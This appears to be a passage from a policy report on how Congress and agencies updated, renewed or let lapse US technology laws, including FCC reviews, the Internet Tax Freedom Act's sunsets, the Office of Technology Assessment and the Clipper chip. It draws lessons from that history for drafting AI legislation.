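The Telecommunications Act required the FCC to review its rules for telecommunications companies every two years and to repeal or change any that competition had made unnecessary. In 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the FCC's view that "necessary" meant closer to "useful" than to "indispensable". That left the agency free to keep most of its existing rules.

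A separate clause required a regular review of the limits on how many broadcast stations and newspapers one company may own. Congress first required the review every two years, then changed it to every four in 2004. One of these limits, from 1975, barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area.

In 2003 the FCC voted to loosen its limits on media ownership. Congress overrode one part, the national cap on television ownership, by setting its own figure and exempting the cap from future reviews. The Prometheus Radio Project, which supports community radio, challenged the rest, and the Third Circuit federal appeals court sent most of it back in 2004. The court also rejected the main change from the FCC's next review, and in 2016 it criticized the agency for not finishing the review due in 2010. The FCC then kept its rules largely as they were, but reversed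 that decision in 2017 after the presidency changed hands. It lost again in 2019 because the court thought it had not properly studied the effect on ownership by women and minorities.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FCC in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the agency had admitted the gaps in its data, asked the public for better evidence, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. By then, the 1975 newspaper rule had stayed in place while much of the newspaper business disappeared. In its next review, the FCC kept a limit on owning two of the four top-rated television stations in a market, but the Eighth Circuit struck that limit down in July 2025.

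The act was partly to blame, along with the courts. It made the FCC reopen the same dispute every few years, though neither side had changed its mind, and did not require the agency to collect the facts that would have narrowed the dispute. It also required the FCC to consider whether competition had made a rule unnecessary, but not whether a new kind of media company needed one.

### Forbearance

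The FCC's other power, to stop applying parts of the law, came from Congress after the agency lost a court case. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the FCC had excused smaller long-distance companies from filing their prices, relying on a clause that let it "modify" the filing requirement. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that modifying the requirement does not include abolishing it. Two years later, Congress explicitly gave the FCC the power it had lacked. The agency must now stop applying a rule, or a provision of the statute itself, to a telecommunications company or service if it is not needed to keep prices fair or protect consumers, and if dropping it serves the public interest. The FCC soon used this power to end price filing for long-distance calls.

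Unusually, a company's petition succeeds if the FCC does not refuse it within a year, or 15 months with an extension. In March 2006 the four commissioners then in office split evenly over Verizon's request about its high-speed services for businesses, so Verizon won without a decision. The appeals court in Washington held that it could not review the result because the agency had not acted. The deadline prevents the drift seen in the media ownership reviews, but it gives a company what it wants whenever officials cannot agree, without any reasons that others can test.

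Forbearance works well for lifting existing rules. When the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, it also chose not to apply more than 700 telephone-era rules to it. But forbearance does not let the agency add a duty or change a service's category, and those 700 exceptions had nothing to apply to once the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2025 that broadband is not a telecommunications service.

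### How rare planned revision is

Few American regulators plan to learn from experience. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for federal programs that committed in advance to re-examine a policy and made a systematic effort to gather new facts in time for the review. They collected 32 candidates by searching earlier reports and asking officials and lawyers, so the list was not a census. Five qualified. Another six promised a review every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried one out. Some programs changed rules without studying their effects, while others studied the effects but left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

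The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) program for air pollution is the most developed of the five. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years, a requirement negotiators added at the last minute in 1977. The EPA has often missed the deadline and has sometimes started a review only after a lawsuit. Still, the reviews moved the standard for airborne particles from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometers, and then to those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. Congress also paid for ten years of research timed for the coming reviews. In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide the rule.

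McCray and colleagues found that such programs came from outside the agencies. Officials dislike reopening settled rules, have small budgets for it and fear looking inconsistent. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that changes. The researchers' best argument for revisiting rules is that nobody has an incentive to pay for research on a question the government has closed. The subject has since drawn more interest. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that Oye and Petersen helped organize, which covered self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

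None of the four internet devices clearly meets both of their conditions. Section 1201 comes closest, since its reviews have fixed dates and include evidence each time, but petitioners have to supply that evidence. The FTC had a good survey in 1998, but Congress required only one review of the rule, within five years, and no further survey. The FCC had the strictest timetable but, on media ownership, admittedly poor data.

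### After *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies, which affects some of these devices more than others. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a statute may still give an agency discretion, for example by directing it to define a term or to regulate as is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide the limits of that discretion and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

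The children's privacy rule has examples on both sides of that line. When the FTC added cookies to the list of identifiers in 2013, it used the clause that tells it to decide what else belongs there, so that addition looks fairly safe. In the same revision, it made children's sites responsible for data that plug-ins collect, based on a broad reading of the statute's words about information gathered on a site's behalf. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought this went beyond what Congress had written. A court would now decide the point for itself. The question may still reach one, because in another 2024 ruling, *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first harms the person suing, so a company founded next year could challenge a rule from 2013.

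Drafters can respond by writing the power to update a statute into its text. The 1996 act's section on universal service, the program that subsidizes telephone and internet connections for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, is a good model. It defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must set periodically in light of new technology. Opponents argued that Congress had handed over too much power, but the Supreme Court upheld the program by six votes to three in June 2025. A statute that sets a training-compute threshold for AI models could similarly authorize an agency to change the threshold, state the threshold's purpose, and require evidence before each change.

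A clause broad enough to cover new technology also lets a new administration interpret it differently, as broadband companies found when the FCC repeatedly moved their service between regulatory categories. Congress can limit these reversals by requiring findings of fact, as it did for forbearance, though a determined agency can usually find facts to support the decision it wants.

The harder objection is that drafters must know in advance which words will need updating. Congress attached no updating clause to "telecommunications service" in 1996 because the meaning seemed plain. Justice Elena Kagan raised a similar problem at oral argument in *Loper Bright*, using a hypothetical law on artificial intelligence whose gaps Congress could not foresee. A general power to define the statute's terms would address part of her concern, if Congress were willing to grant it. Jamison reports that members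 and witnesses at a March 2026 House hearing on the 1996 act largely agreed that the framework was out of date, but not on what should replace it.

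## Do sunset clauses make Congress think again?

Delegated rulemaking lets officials update a law, whereas a sunset clause gives that job back to the legislature, with a deadline. Only one of the period's nine main internet statutes, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, had a sunset clause covering the whole act. Congress renewed it eight times in 17 years and then made it permanent. Congress used two of the renewals to fix the act's wording, something it failed to do for the 180-day email rule. But members seem to have given little weight to evidence on whether the country needed the act, including evidence that Congress itself had ordered.

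### A pause with a study attached

The act barred new taxes on internet access. It also barred discriminatory taxes, such as a higher rate on a book bought online than on the same book in a local shop. Whether online shops had to collect ordinary sales tax was a separate question, though members often argued about the two together. Thirteen states already taxed internet access, and a grandfather clause let them continue.

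The moratorium began as a way to postpone new taxes while a commission studied the subject, according to *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (White, 2007), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress. The ideas being discussed included a "bit tax", which would have charged people by how much they used the internet.

The Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce had eight members from state and local governments, eight from industry and consumer groups, and three from the federal government. Its report could include only findings that two-thirds of the 19 members, or 13, supported. Neither of the two large groups could reach 13 even with all three federal members on its side, so the commission could advise Congress only if members of both groups agreed.

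The commission did not settle the question. At the last of its four meetings, in Dallas in March 2000, 11 members backed a set of tax proposals. Jones (2000), in *Commission Fails To Reach Consensus on E-Commerce*, described them to the nation's mayors as exemptions and loopholes that would drain local budgets. Two-thirds of the members did agree that Congress should deal with online privacy and the gap between people with and without internet access, according to Nextgov's *E-commerce taxation report on to Congress* (2000). The majority sent its tax proposals to Congress anyway, after a 10-to-8 vote, according to Internet News' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*. Those proposals are not formal recommendations, according to the commission's own account, which the Michael O. Leavitt Center for Politics & Public Service keeps online.

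A House committee then backed a five-year extension. Its report, *Internet Nondiscrimination Act of 2000* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000), quotes the two-thirds rule in a footnote. The bill did not become law, and the moratorium ran out in October 2001. Congress could still learn something from an 11-vote majority about where the disagreement lay. But the study had been the reason for the pause, and when it failed to answer the main question, Congress simply lengthened the pause.

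### Eight renewals

The table combines the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* with details from the House Judiciary Committee's *Internet Tax Freedom Act Amendments Act of 2007* (2007).

| Date of law | New end date | What else Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | November 2003 | Nothing |
| December 2004 | November 2007 | Protected DSL from tax, let states tax internet phone calls, ordered GAO studies |
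| October 2007 | November 2014 | Redefined "internet access", allowed certain general business taxes |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Nothing |
| December 2014 | October 2015 | Nothing |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | October 2016 | Nothing |
| February 2016 | None | Ended the older state taxes from July 2020 |

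The 2004 renewal shows a sunset clause working well. Some states had begun to tax DSL, a fast internet connection over a telephone wire, on the theory that it was a telecommunications service, while cable connections stayed tax-free. The Telecommunications Act had never solved this classification problem. Congress had to pass a renewal bill anyway, and it used the bill to treat the two technologies alike.

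Congress also acted very late. The moratorium had already lapsed for about five weeks in 2001. It expired again on November 1, 2003 (Maguire and Noto, *Internet Taxation*, 2005), and stayed expired for 13 months. The House had wanted to make the ban permanent and abolish the grandfather clause (U.S. House of Representatives, *Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act*, committee report), but the Senate did not agree. The gap probably did little damage, because the new law applied retroactively and a state that hurried to impose a tax could expect Congress to cancel it.

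The 2004 law also told the GAO to study the moratorium's effects, which gave Congress a second chance to base a renewal on evidence. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2006) used a survey of about 1,500 households and federal data on internet providers to compare places that taxed internet access with places that did not. Taxes made no statistically significant difference to where companies built fast networks. The result for whether households subscribed was significant only at the 10% level, so it could plausibly have arisen by chance, and the GAO could not tell whether the tax or something else about those states explained it. Income mattered far more, with high-income households 39 percentage points more likely to subscribe than lower-income ones.

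The GAO recorded only whether a state taxed access, not how heavily, so it could have missed the effect of a high tax. Even so, its analysis directly tested the act's main premise, that state taxes would hold back the internet, and the support it found was weak at best. The evidence for the states' complaint was not much stronger. White testified that abolishing the older taxes would cost the states that collected them about 0.1% of their tax revenue, and that nobody could say how much other states had lost, because nobody knew what they would have taxed.

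These findings had little visible influence in 2007. The House committee's summary of the 2004 law mentioned the GAO's comparison of taxing and non-taxing states but left out the result, and it gave the comparison the date of the GAO's other report, on revenue. *The Case for Tax-Free Internet Access* (2007), in which the think tank ITIF argued for making the moratorium permanent, noted that the United States had fallen from 4th to 15th in broadband adoption among 30 developed countries since 2001. The moratorium was in force for most of that time, so the decline is poor evidence that it helped.

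In committee, members mostly argued over how long the extension should last. They rejected a permanent moratorium by 21 votes to 15, although 21 of them had co-sponsored bills for one. They adopted an eight-year extension by 20 to 18, then reopened the vote and defeated it by 22 to 17. They also rejected six years by 21 to 16 before approving four years unanimously. The House passed that bill by 405 to 2. The Senate changed four years to seven so that Congress could "revisit the moratorium" in light of new technology, according to a floor statement in Vote Smart's *Internet Tax Freedom Act Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). Internet News' *Bill Extending Internet Tax Ban Goes to Bush* (2007) reports that the House accepted the change by 402 to 0.

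The one thing members had learned since 2004 was how the states were reading the law. Eight states still taxed the network capacity that internet providers bought to serve their customers. The GAO thought the 2004 wording allowed this, but the companies disagreed, and Congress rewrote the definition in the companies' favor. Nine Republicans on the committee observed that nearly every renewal had changed the act, largely to stop states from getting around it. They took this as an argument against sunsets, since Congress can amend a permanent law too. That is possible in theory, but Congress never amended the 180-day email rule.

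By July 2014, when the House debated making the ban permanent, the argument for it had reversed. In the Congressional Record's *Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2014), John Conyers, the Michigan Democrat who had blocked a permanent ban in 2007, recalled that Congress had meant to nurture a new industry and had made the ban temporary so that it could adjust to new conditions. Bob Goodlatte, the committee's Republican chairman, answered that the ban should be permanent because the internet was now everywhere and nobody could do without it. If the internet needs protection both when it is new and when it is indispensable, it is hard to think of any fact that would end the ban. Two of Goodlatte's main figures, an average communications tax of 13.5% and an estimate of how much telecommunications had raised productivity, dated from the 2007 renewal.

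Critics had newer figures, but they were not strong. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End* argued for ending the ban, and the center estimated that states were losing up to $6.5 billion a year in revenue they could not collect. That estimate assumes that every state and city would apply its full sales tax to internet access. The Congressional Research Service noted that only about 6% of offline adults gave cost as the reason, and that many people would probably have bought access even at a higher price.

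Goodlatte's committee had approved the bill 30 to 4, after defeating a four-year extension, according to Next TV's *Permanent Ban On ISP Tax Passes House Judiciary*. The Senate did not take up the bill in time. Over the next 15 months, Congress extended the act five times in spending bills, once for 11 days, and changed nothing else in it. The permanent ban passed in February 2016 as part of a customs enforcement law.

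### Learning, bargaining and lobbying

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts that the First Congress debated whether its import tax should expire, and that James Madison, who wanted it to, won. Gersen argues that a legislature acting on a new danger knows little and is often frightened, but by the time the law comes up for renewal, the legislature has more facts and is less afraid. Lobbyists who will need its vote again also have a reason to be truthful, because members can punish them later for a false claim.

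This reasoning works best when a question has a right answer that time will help to reveal. More information is less likely to resolve a disagreement between people who want different things. And if the first decision was probably correct, a renewal makes Congress spend time and effort passing the law again and gives opponents an easy chance to kill it. Gersen also notes that temporary laws can serve politicians. A company will pay less for a benefit that lasts three years than for a permanent one, but legislators may gain more overall by selling the short one repeatedly.

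In 2007, members who wanted a permanent tax ban listed more than thirty companies and trade associations that agreed with them, including AT&T, Comcast, Apple and Yahoo. Governors and public employees' unions opposed a permanent ban. Because the temporary ban kept coming up for renewal, both sides regularly got a hearing. The deadline also gave Conyers leverage in 2014, when he wanted the House to pass a bill on online sales taxes along with any extension. Cases where a lobbyist's earlier forecast later embarrassed anyone are harder to find.

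Gersen's own evidence on whether Congress uses new information is mixed. Congress kept renewing a tax credit for employers after extensive research had found that it hardly affected whom they hired, but it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, goes further and denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find this argument compelling for taxes but reply that Kysar applies it too broadly. Because the Internet Tax Freedom Act is a tax law, and taxes are the one area where both sides expect sunsets to disappoint, its record should count for somewhat less in other areas.

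Businesses usually object that sunset clauses deny investors the certainty they need. The Republicans of 2007 wrote that companies spend billions on networks and need to know their future costs before they can borrow the money. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, answers in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if laws are to keep up with society, and that laws that fit give people more certainty in the long run. Her argument is plausible for a rule that Congress revises at each deadline, but it doesn't apply to an 11-day extension.

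Ranchordás's *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends sunset clauses for fast-moving technologies, along with small regulatory experiments and "sunrise clauses", which set rules for a technology before it arrives. It advises regulators who are unsure which rules are best to experiment in favor of innovation, but expressly excludes doubt about risks to public health or safety. In a later article, Ranchordás would delay rules for products such as social robots and driverless cars until more is known, and use sunrise clauses where a coming technology may be a source of risk. Most of the doubt about frontier AI concerns risk, so someone who follows Ranchordás would probably want safety duties in place before the models that need them, with an end date in case the danger does not appear.

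### State agencies and a cybersecurity law

The first American state passed a general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states eventually followed, encouraged by Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. These laws usually give agencies and licensing boards a fixed term, typically four to twelve years according to Mercatus Center (2015), a study from a free-market research group. Before each term ends, legislative staff or state auditors review the agency and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone.

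Enthusiasm for sunset laws soon faded. Gersen reports that sunset reviews took agencies and committees a lot of work for uncertain benefits, and cites the complaint that legislatures had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would have repealed anyway. Congress debated a general sunset law of its own but never passed one.

The Mercatus Center views sunset reviews more favorably, as a way for legislators to bargain with agencies. Many state legislators work part-time and know much less about an agency than its staff do, but an agency that could be abolished next year answers their questions. Jones and Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that states that put agencies on a sunset timetable show the most consistent economic gains, though the gains vary widely. Sunsets on individual rules helped only where legislators actually examined the rules and a rule expired if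 nobody acted. States that take their sunset reviews seriously may also be better governed in other ways, which would explain part of the result.

The finding poses a problem for safety rules. Agencies and lobbyists will ignore the threat of expiry unless it is credible. A legislature can tolerate letting the occasional licensing board lapse to show that the threat is real, but people may get hurt if it lets a necessary safety rule lapse.

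The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed although both parties broadly supported it. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking attempts with each other and with the government, and Congress had set it to expire after ten years. In September 2025, members had renewal bills ready, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the responsible Senate committee, objected to a simple extension because he wanted other changes. A stopgap spending bill that would also have extended the act failed in the Senate, and the act expired on the first day of the resulting government shutdown. Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that reopened the government, but only until January 30, 2026.

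The law still covered information companies had shared before it lapsed, because its drafters had written an exception. It did not cover information shared during the six-week lapse. Hardly anyone in Congress thought the law had failed, so we can't tell from the lapse whether members had reconsidered it.

### When a temporary rule is worth the risk

An invented example shows how much the chance of an accidental lapse matters. Suppose a safety rule costs society $4 billion in one period and $6 billion in the next. There is a 20% chance that the danger it guards against is real, and everyone learns whether it is after the first period. If it is real, each period without the rule causes a loss of L.

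- A permanent rule costs 4 + 6 = 10, whether or not the danger is real.
- Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is, society suffers L in the first period and then pays 6 for a rule in the second. The expected cost is 0.2 × (L + 6).
- A temporary rule costs 4 in the first period. If the danger turns out to be unreal, the rule expires. If the danger is real, Congress tries to renew the rule and fails 10% of the time. The expected cost is 4 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × L).

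| Loss if unprotected (L) | Permanent rule | Waiting | Temporary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 201.2 | 25.1 |

Waiting is the best choice when the possible loss, L, is below about 22. The temporary rule is best from there to about 246, and the permanent rule is best above that. When L is very large, even a small chance of failing to renew a rule that turned out to be necessary outweighs the benefit to society of letting an unnecessary one expire.

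A low chance of failed renewal can offset a large loss. At L = 1,000, the temporary rule is better than the permanent one only if renewal fails less than about 2.4% of the time. At L = 100, the temporary rule would still be slightly better if Congress failed to make a quarter of the necessary renewals. Two of the first three renewals of the Internet Tax Freedom Act were late, so 10% looks optimistic, though Congress might try harder if lives were at stake.

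Two of the example's assumptions favor the temporary rule. The first is that Congress drops the rule whenever the danger is unreal. If members instead renewed it out of habit, the whole saving would disappear, and at L = 100 the temporary rule would cost 11.9, more than the permanent one. The second is that Congress keeps a permanent rule forever. If Congress repealed an unnecessary permanent rule half the time, the permanent rule would cost 7.6 on average, and it would cost less than the temporary rule once L passed 126.

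The most generous assumption is that everyone learns the truth after one period. The GAO had about a year to study a simple tax with a clear before and after, and its result was only borderline significant. An AI danger that has not yet caused an accident may be real or imaginary, and a first period without accidents is weak evidence either way. If Congress mistook the lack of accidents for proof of safety, it would deliberately let a necessary rule expire.

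### Expiry dates in AI bills

A moratorium on state law works the opposite way from a safety rule, because states cannot enforce anything while it lasts and regain their power if it lapses. An accidental lapse is therefore less worrying than the lapse of a safety rule. The main concern is instead the years before the lapse, which resemble the waiting option unless a federal rule is also in place.

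In May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Supporters cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. But the tax act initially ran for three years, created a commission, covered one narrow subject, and let states keep taxes they already had. The AI moratorium would have lasted more than three times as long, created no commission, and applied to laws already in force.

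Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Two of them then negotiated a shorter, five-year version, but that deal collapsed within days. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because senators who had backed the idea, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to drop it after the deal failed.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, contains three-year sunsets, while the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would preempt state law with no end date. Three years, the original term of the tax act, leaves little time to learn. In December 2004, Congress ordered the GAO to study the tax ban. The GAO published its second report 17 months later, which would be nearly half of a three-year term. With a three-year law, Congress would have to commission the study as soon as the law took effect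 and specify in the law what data companies must hand over for it.

Utah has already renewed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 once. The act requires businesses to disclose in certain cases that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office that can relax rules for companies while they test products. The legislature originally set the act to expire after one year. In 2025 it extended the date to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the duty to disclose. Like the repeal of the state's digital signature law, the renewal is a sign that Utah revisits its technology statutes. But the legislature had only a year of experience with the act, and renewal is easier there than in Congress, since one party controls the legislature and the governor's office and members meet every winter.

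In a federal law, which provisions expire together may matter as much as how many years they last. A typical bargain preempts state AI rules in favor of uniform national ones, and in return developers accept federal duties such as testing or reporting. If the duties expired but the preemption did not, nobody could regulate, and a developer who wanted that result would only need Congress to do nothing. If the preemption expired first, developers would face federal duties and state laws at once. A single expiration date for both gives each side a reason to negotiate, because each risks losing something if Congress does not act.

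The statute should also settle what happens to state law on that date. Montana had a tax rule ready to take effect as soon as the federal tax moratorium ended. States could do the same with AI laws, and companies would then have to comply with dozens of them overnight unless Congress provided a notice period.

The duty to report accidents and the office that tests models should outlast the rest of the law, because Congress would otherwise lose its evidence when it most needed it. Legal protection for companies that reported in good faith should also survive, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2025. The compute threshold is the part most likely to go out of date, and an agency should be able to revise it. If it expired instead, the law might apply to nobody.

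The example above suggests a rough way to divide the safety duties. A sunset suits duties the country could tolerate losing by accident for a few months, such as a requirement to publish a policy. A duty that guards against a catastrophe needs a review clause, or at least a rule that keeps it in force while Congress debates. The sunset date should fall well away from October 1, when the government's funding runs out and an unrelated dispute can hold up a renewal.

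Permanent preemption has the opposite problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would get their power back only if Congress passed another law, which 41 senators could block.

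## Where did Congress get its technical knowledge in the 1990s?

When a deadline forces Congress to vote again, members need to know what has changed since the last vote. From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own office for that purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress closed the OTA about four months before it passed the Telecommunications Act. It then relied more on affected industries, committees of scientists, outside researchers, agency staff and advocates, all of which had existed alongside the OTA.

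### An office for Congress

In the 1960s, a congressional committee that wanted advice on a new technology mostly had to ask the executive agencies, which would spend the money if Congress funded it. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained to the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that year, and it opened in early 1974.

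The board of the Office of Technology Assessment had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* recounts that despite this balance, board members at first placed their own aides on the staff, and that in 1977 critics accused Senator Edward Kennedy of running the office for himself. The office's second director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring. He recalled that when a senator threatened to halve his budget, he answered that he would rather have half the money and a credible organization.

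By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself, and employed fewer than 200 people. It had produced about 750 publications, a few hundred of them book-length.

Only a committee chairman, the board or the director could start a study at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office also wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and the board had to approve. A small team then spent 18 months to two years on the study, at a cost of about $500,000. It recruited an advisory panel from the opposing sides, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The office consulted some 2,000 outside experts a year. The team's final report set out several options with their likely consequences and left the choice to members. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* connects experts' behavior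 to the institution they work for. The OTA needed the support of both parties, so it had good reason not to take sides.

The OTA's clearest success concerned lie detectors. In 1983 a committee asked whether polygraphs worked, and the office found no scientific support for using them to screen employees for security. Five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers. Few other studies led so directly to a law. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* also noted that the office's work only occasionally had a clear effect on a decision. More often the office helped committees work out what to ask. Members had little time to read, and one senator wanted the one-page summaries cut to fit an index card.

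### What the office told Congress about email

The 1986 statute with the 180-day email rule is a good test of the OTA's influence, because the office had studied electronic surveillance in time to inform the law. A House Judiciary subcommittee and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs had requested the study. OTA staff questioned more than 140 parts of federal agencies, and six reported that they monitored or intercepted email or planned to. FBI and Justice Department officials attended a workshop with the ACLU, and the Justice Department reviewed a draft of the study.

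The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985) identified five stages at which someone could intercept an email: in the sender's computer, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, on paper if the email company printed it for delivery, and in the copy the company kept. Existing law offered little or no protection at most of these stages. The staff gave Congress three options. It could protect email at every stage as strongly as a first-class letter, set different levels of protection for different stages, or wait for the courts.

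Work on the legislation began before the study. Patrick Leahy asked the Justice Department about email in 1984, and he and Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee, introduced matching bills a month before the OTA published. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) quotes the office's finding that legal protection for email was "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". Senators replaced Leahy's first bill to meet objections, particularly from the Justice Department and radio hobbyists, and more than 40 companies and associations supported the new version.

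In 1986 Congress accepted the diagnosis but passed over the better first option for a compromise close to the second. The first option would have required investigators to get a court order based on probable cause to read a person's mailbox, wherever it was and however old the messages were. For copies that companies kept for their own purposes, the staff suggested borrowing a lower standard from a cable television law. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit reached much the same rule as the first option for mailboxes by interpreting the Constitution.

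### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The House voted on funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a week after the Senate had approved Jim Exon's ban on indecent material online. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed keeping a smaller OTA inside the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) records that the plan lost by 213 votes to 214, and that Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result. The Congressional Record (1995) for June 22 shows that the House voted again and Houghton won by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that his plan did not pass, but it did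 pass the House and was left out of the final law.

The Senate's Republican leaders wanted to abolish the Office of Technology Assessment. The Senate Appropriations Committee also refused to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service because it believed the merger would harm the Service. The final bill set aside about $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, according to the Congressional Record, and the office closed at the end of September.

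The critics' best argument was that studies came out after members had already written the laws, a complaint made by Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that the agency's director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened but said his staff gave interim reports and testimony when committees asked. Former employees added that most of their subjects kept coming back, so a study that came too late for one bill could be in time for the next. That is a fair defense for studies of email privacy or telephone competition, but it does not help with a bill like Exon's, which went from introduction to the president's signature in a year.

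Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, said that other agencies did the same work as the OTA. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) found that members had also worried about duplication when they first debated the office. The complaint was weak both times. A Research Service employee who had also worked at the OTA told The New Atlantis that a two-week job used to count as a major project at the Service. The General Accounting Office mostly audited existing programs.

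The accusation of bias came largely from one dispute. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote a paper under contract for the OTA. It concluded that President Reagan's proposed missile shield was too unlikely to work to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon objected, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the program. Carter's paper had skipped the usual advisory panel, so the critics had a point about procedure. Two later studies went through more review and were still pessimistic. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, said in 2016 that the OTA had reported the shield wouldn't work as claimed because that was plainly the case.

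Houghton thought that members "deluged with advice" needed an honest broker more than ever. But the office had worked for committee chairmen, and most of the new members had barely heard of it. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," John Gibbons, the office's director until 1993, told Leary.

### The copyright bargain

On copyright, Congress had long relied on the affected industries for expertise. In an extract from her book *Digital Copyright* on the Linux news site LWN, law professor Jessica Litman writes that around 1900 Congress began asking those industries to negotiate bills among themselves and send it the text. By the 1920s the industries would unite to block any bill that skipped this step.

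In 1993 the Clinton administration put Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents, in charge of a group on copyright and the internet. The group's 1995 report treated even a temporary copy in a computer's memory as a copy under the law, and proposed banning tools that break digital locks. Lehman told Congress there had "never been a more open process than this". The group's main premise was that copyright owners would not put valuable work online without stronger protection. This soon proved wrong for news, as the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and CNN all had websites well before Congress acted. The premise was more plausible for movies, because film studios did hold back.

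Congress did not pass the first bills. Telephone companies and internet providers opposed being held liable for their customers' copying, and the Digital Future Coalition, an alliance of libraries, scholars and electronics makers, opposed most of the other provisions. Lehman then took his proposals to a treaty conference in Geneva in December 1996, which produced two treaties for Congress to implement, with language softer than his proposals. In 1998 members had the providers and the copyright owners bargain directly, with Bob Goodlatte running some of the sessions. Those talks produced the system of takedown notices.

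The negotiators knew their own businesses well. For example, companies that service computers got an exemption because courts had held that turning on a customer's machine could illegally copy its software. The act even protects boat hull designs.

A reviewer of Litman's book in the magazine *Reason* objects that the public, copyright's supposed beneficiary, was not represented in the negotiations. That is slightly too strong, since the libraries spoke for some readers and won changes. *Toward a “New Deal” for Copyright in the Information Age*, a law review essay on the book, argues that an incomprehensible law may be tolerable among companies that all have copyright lawyers but is much worse for a person who copies music for a friend.

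Companies that did not exist yet were missing too. The takedown system was designed largely for infringing files stored on a service's own computers. In mid-1999, about seven months after Clinton signed the act, a college student released Napster, which let people copy music directly from one another's machines. It had tens of millions of users by the end of 2000. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that copyright owners could not use the act's special subpoenas to identify people who shared files this way. The judges found no sign that Congress had been aware in 1998 that people might do so.

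### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) to encrypt telephone calls. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

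For this to work, the chip had to identify itself, so it sent a 128-bit block with each call. The block contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for catching errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype computer card that used the same system. A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, so a cheat could try random blocks on a card until one passed. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so 65,536 attempts would take about 42 minutes. The cheat could then use the government's strong encryption while sending investigators a useless block.

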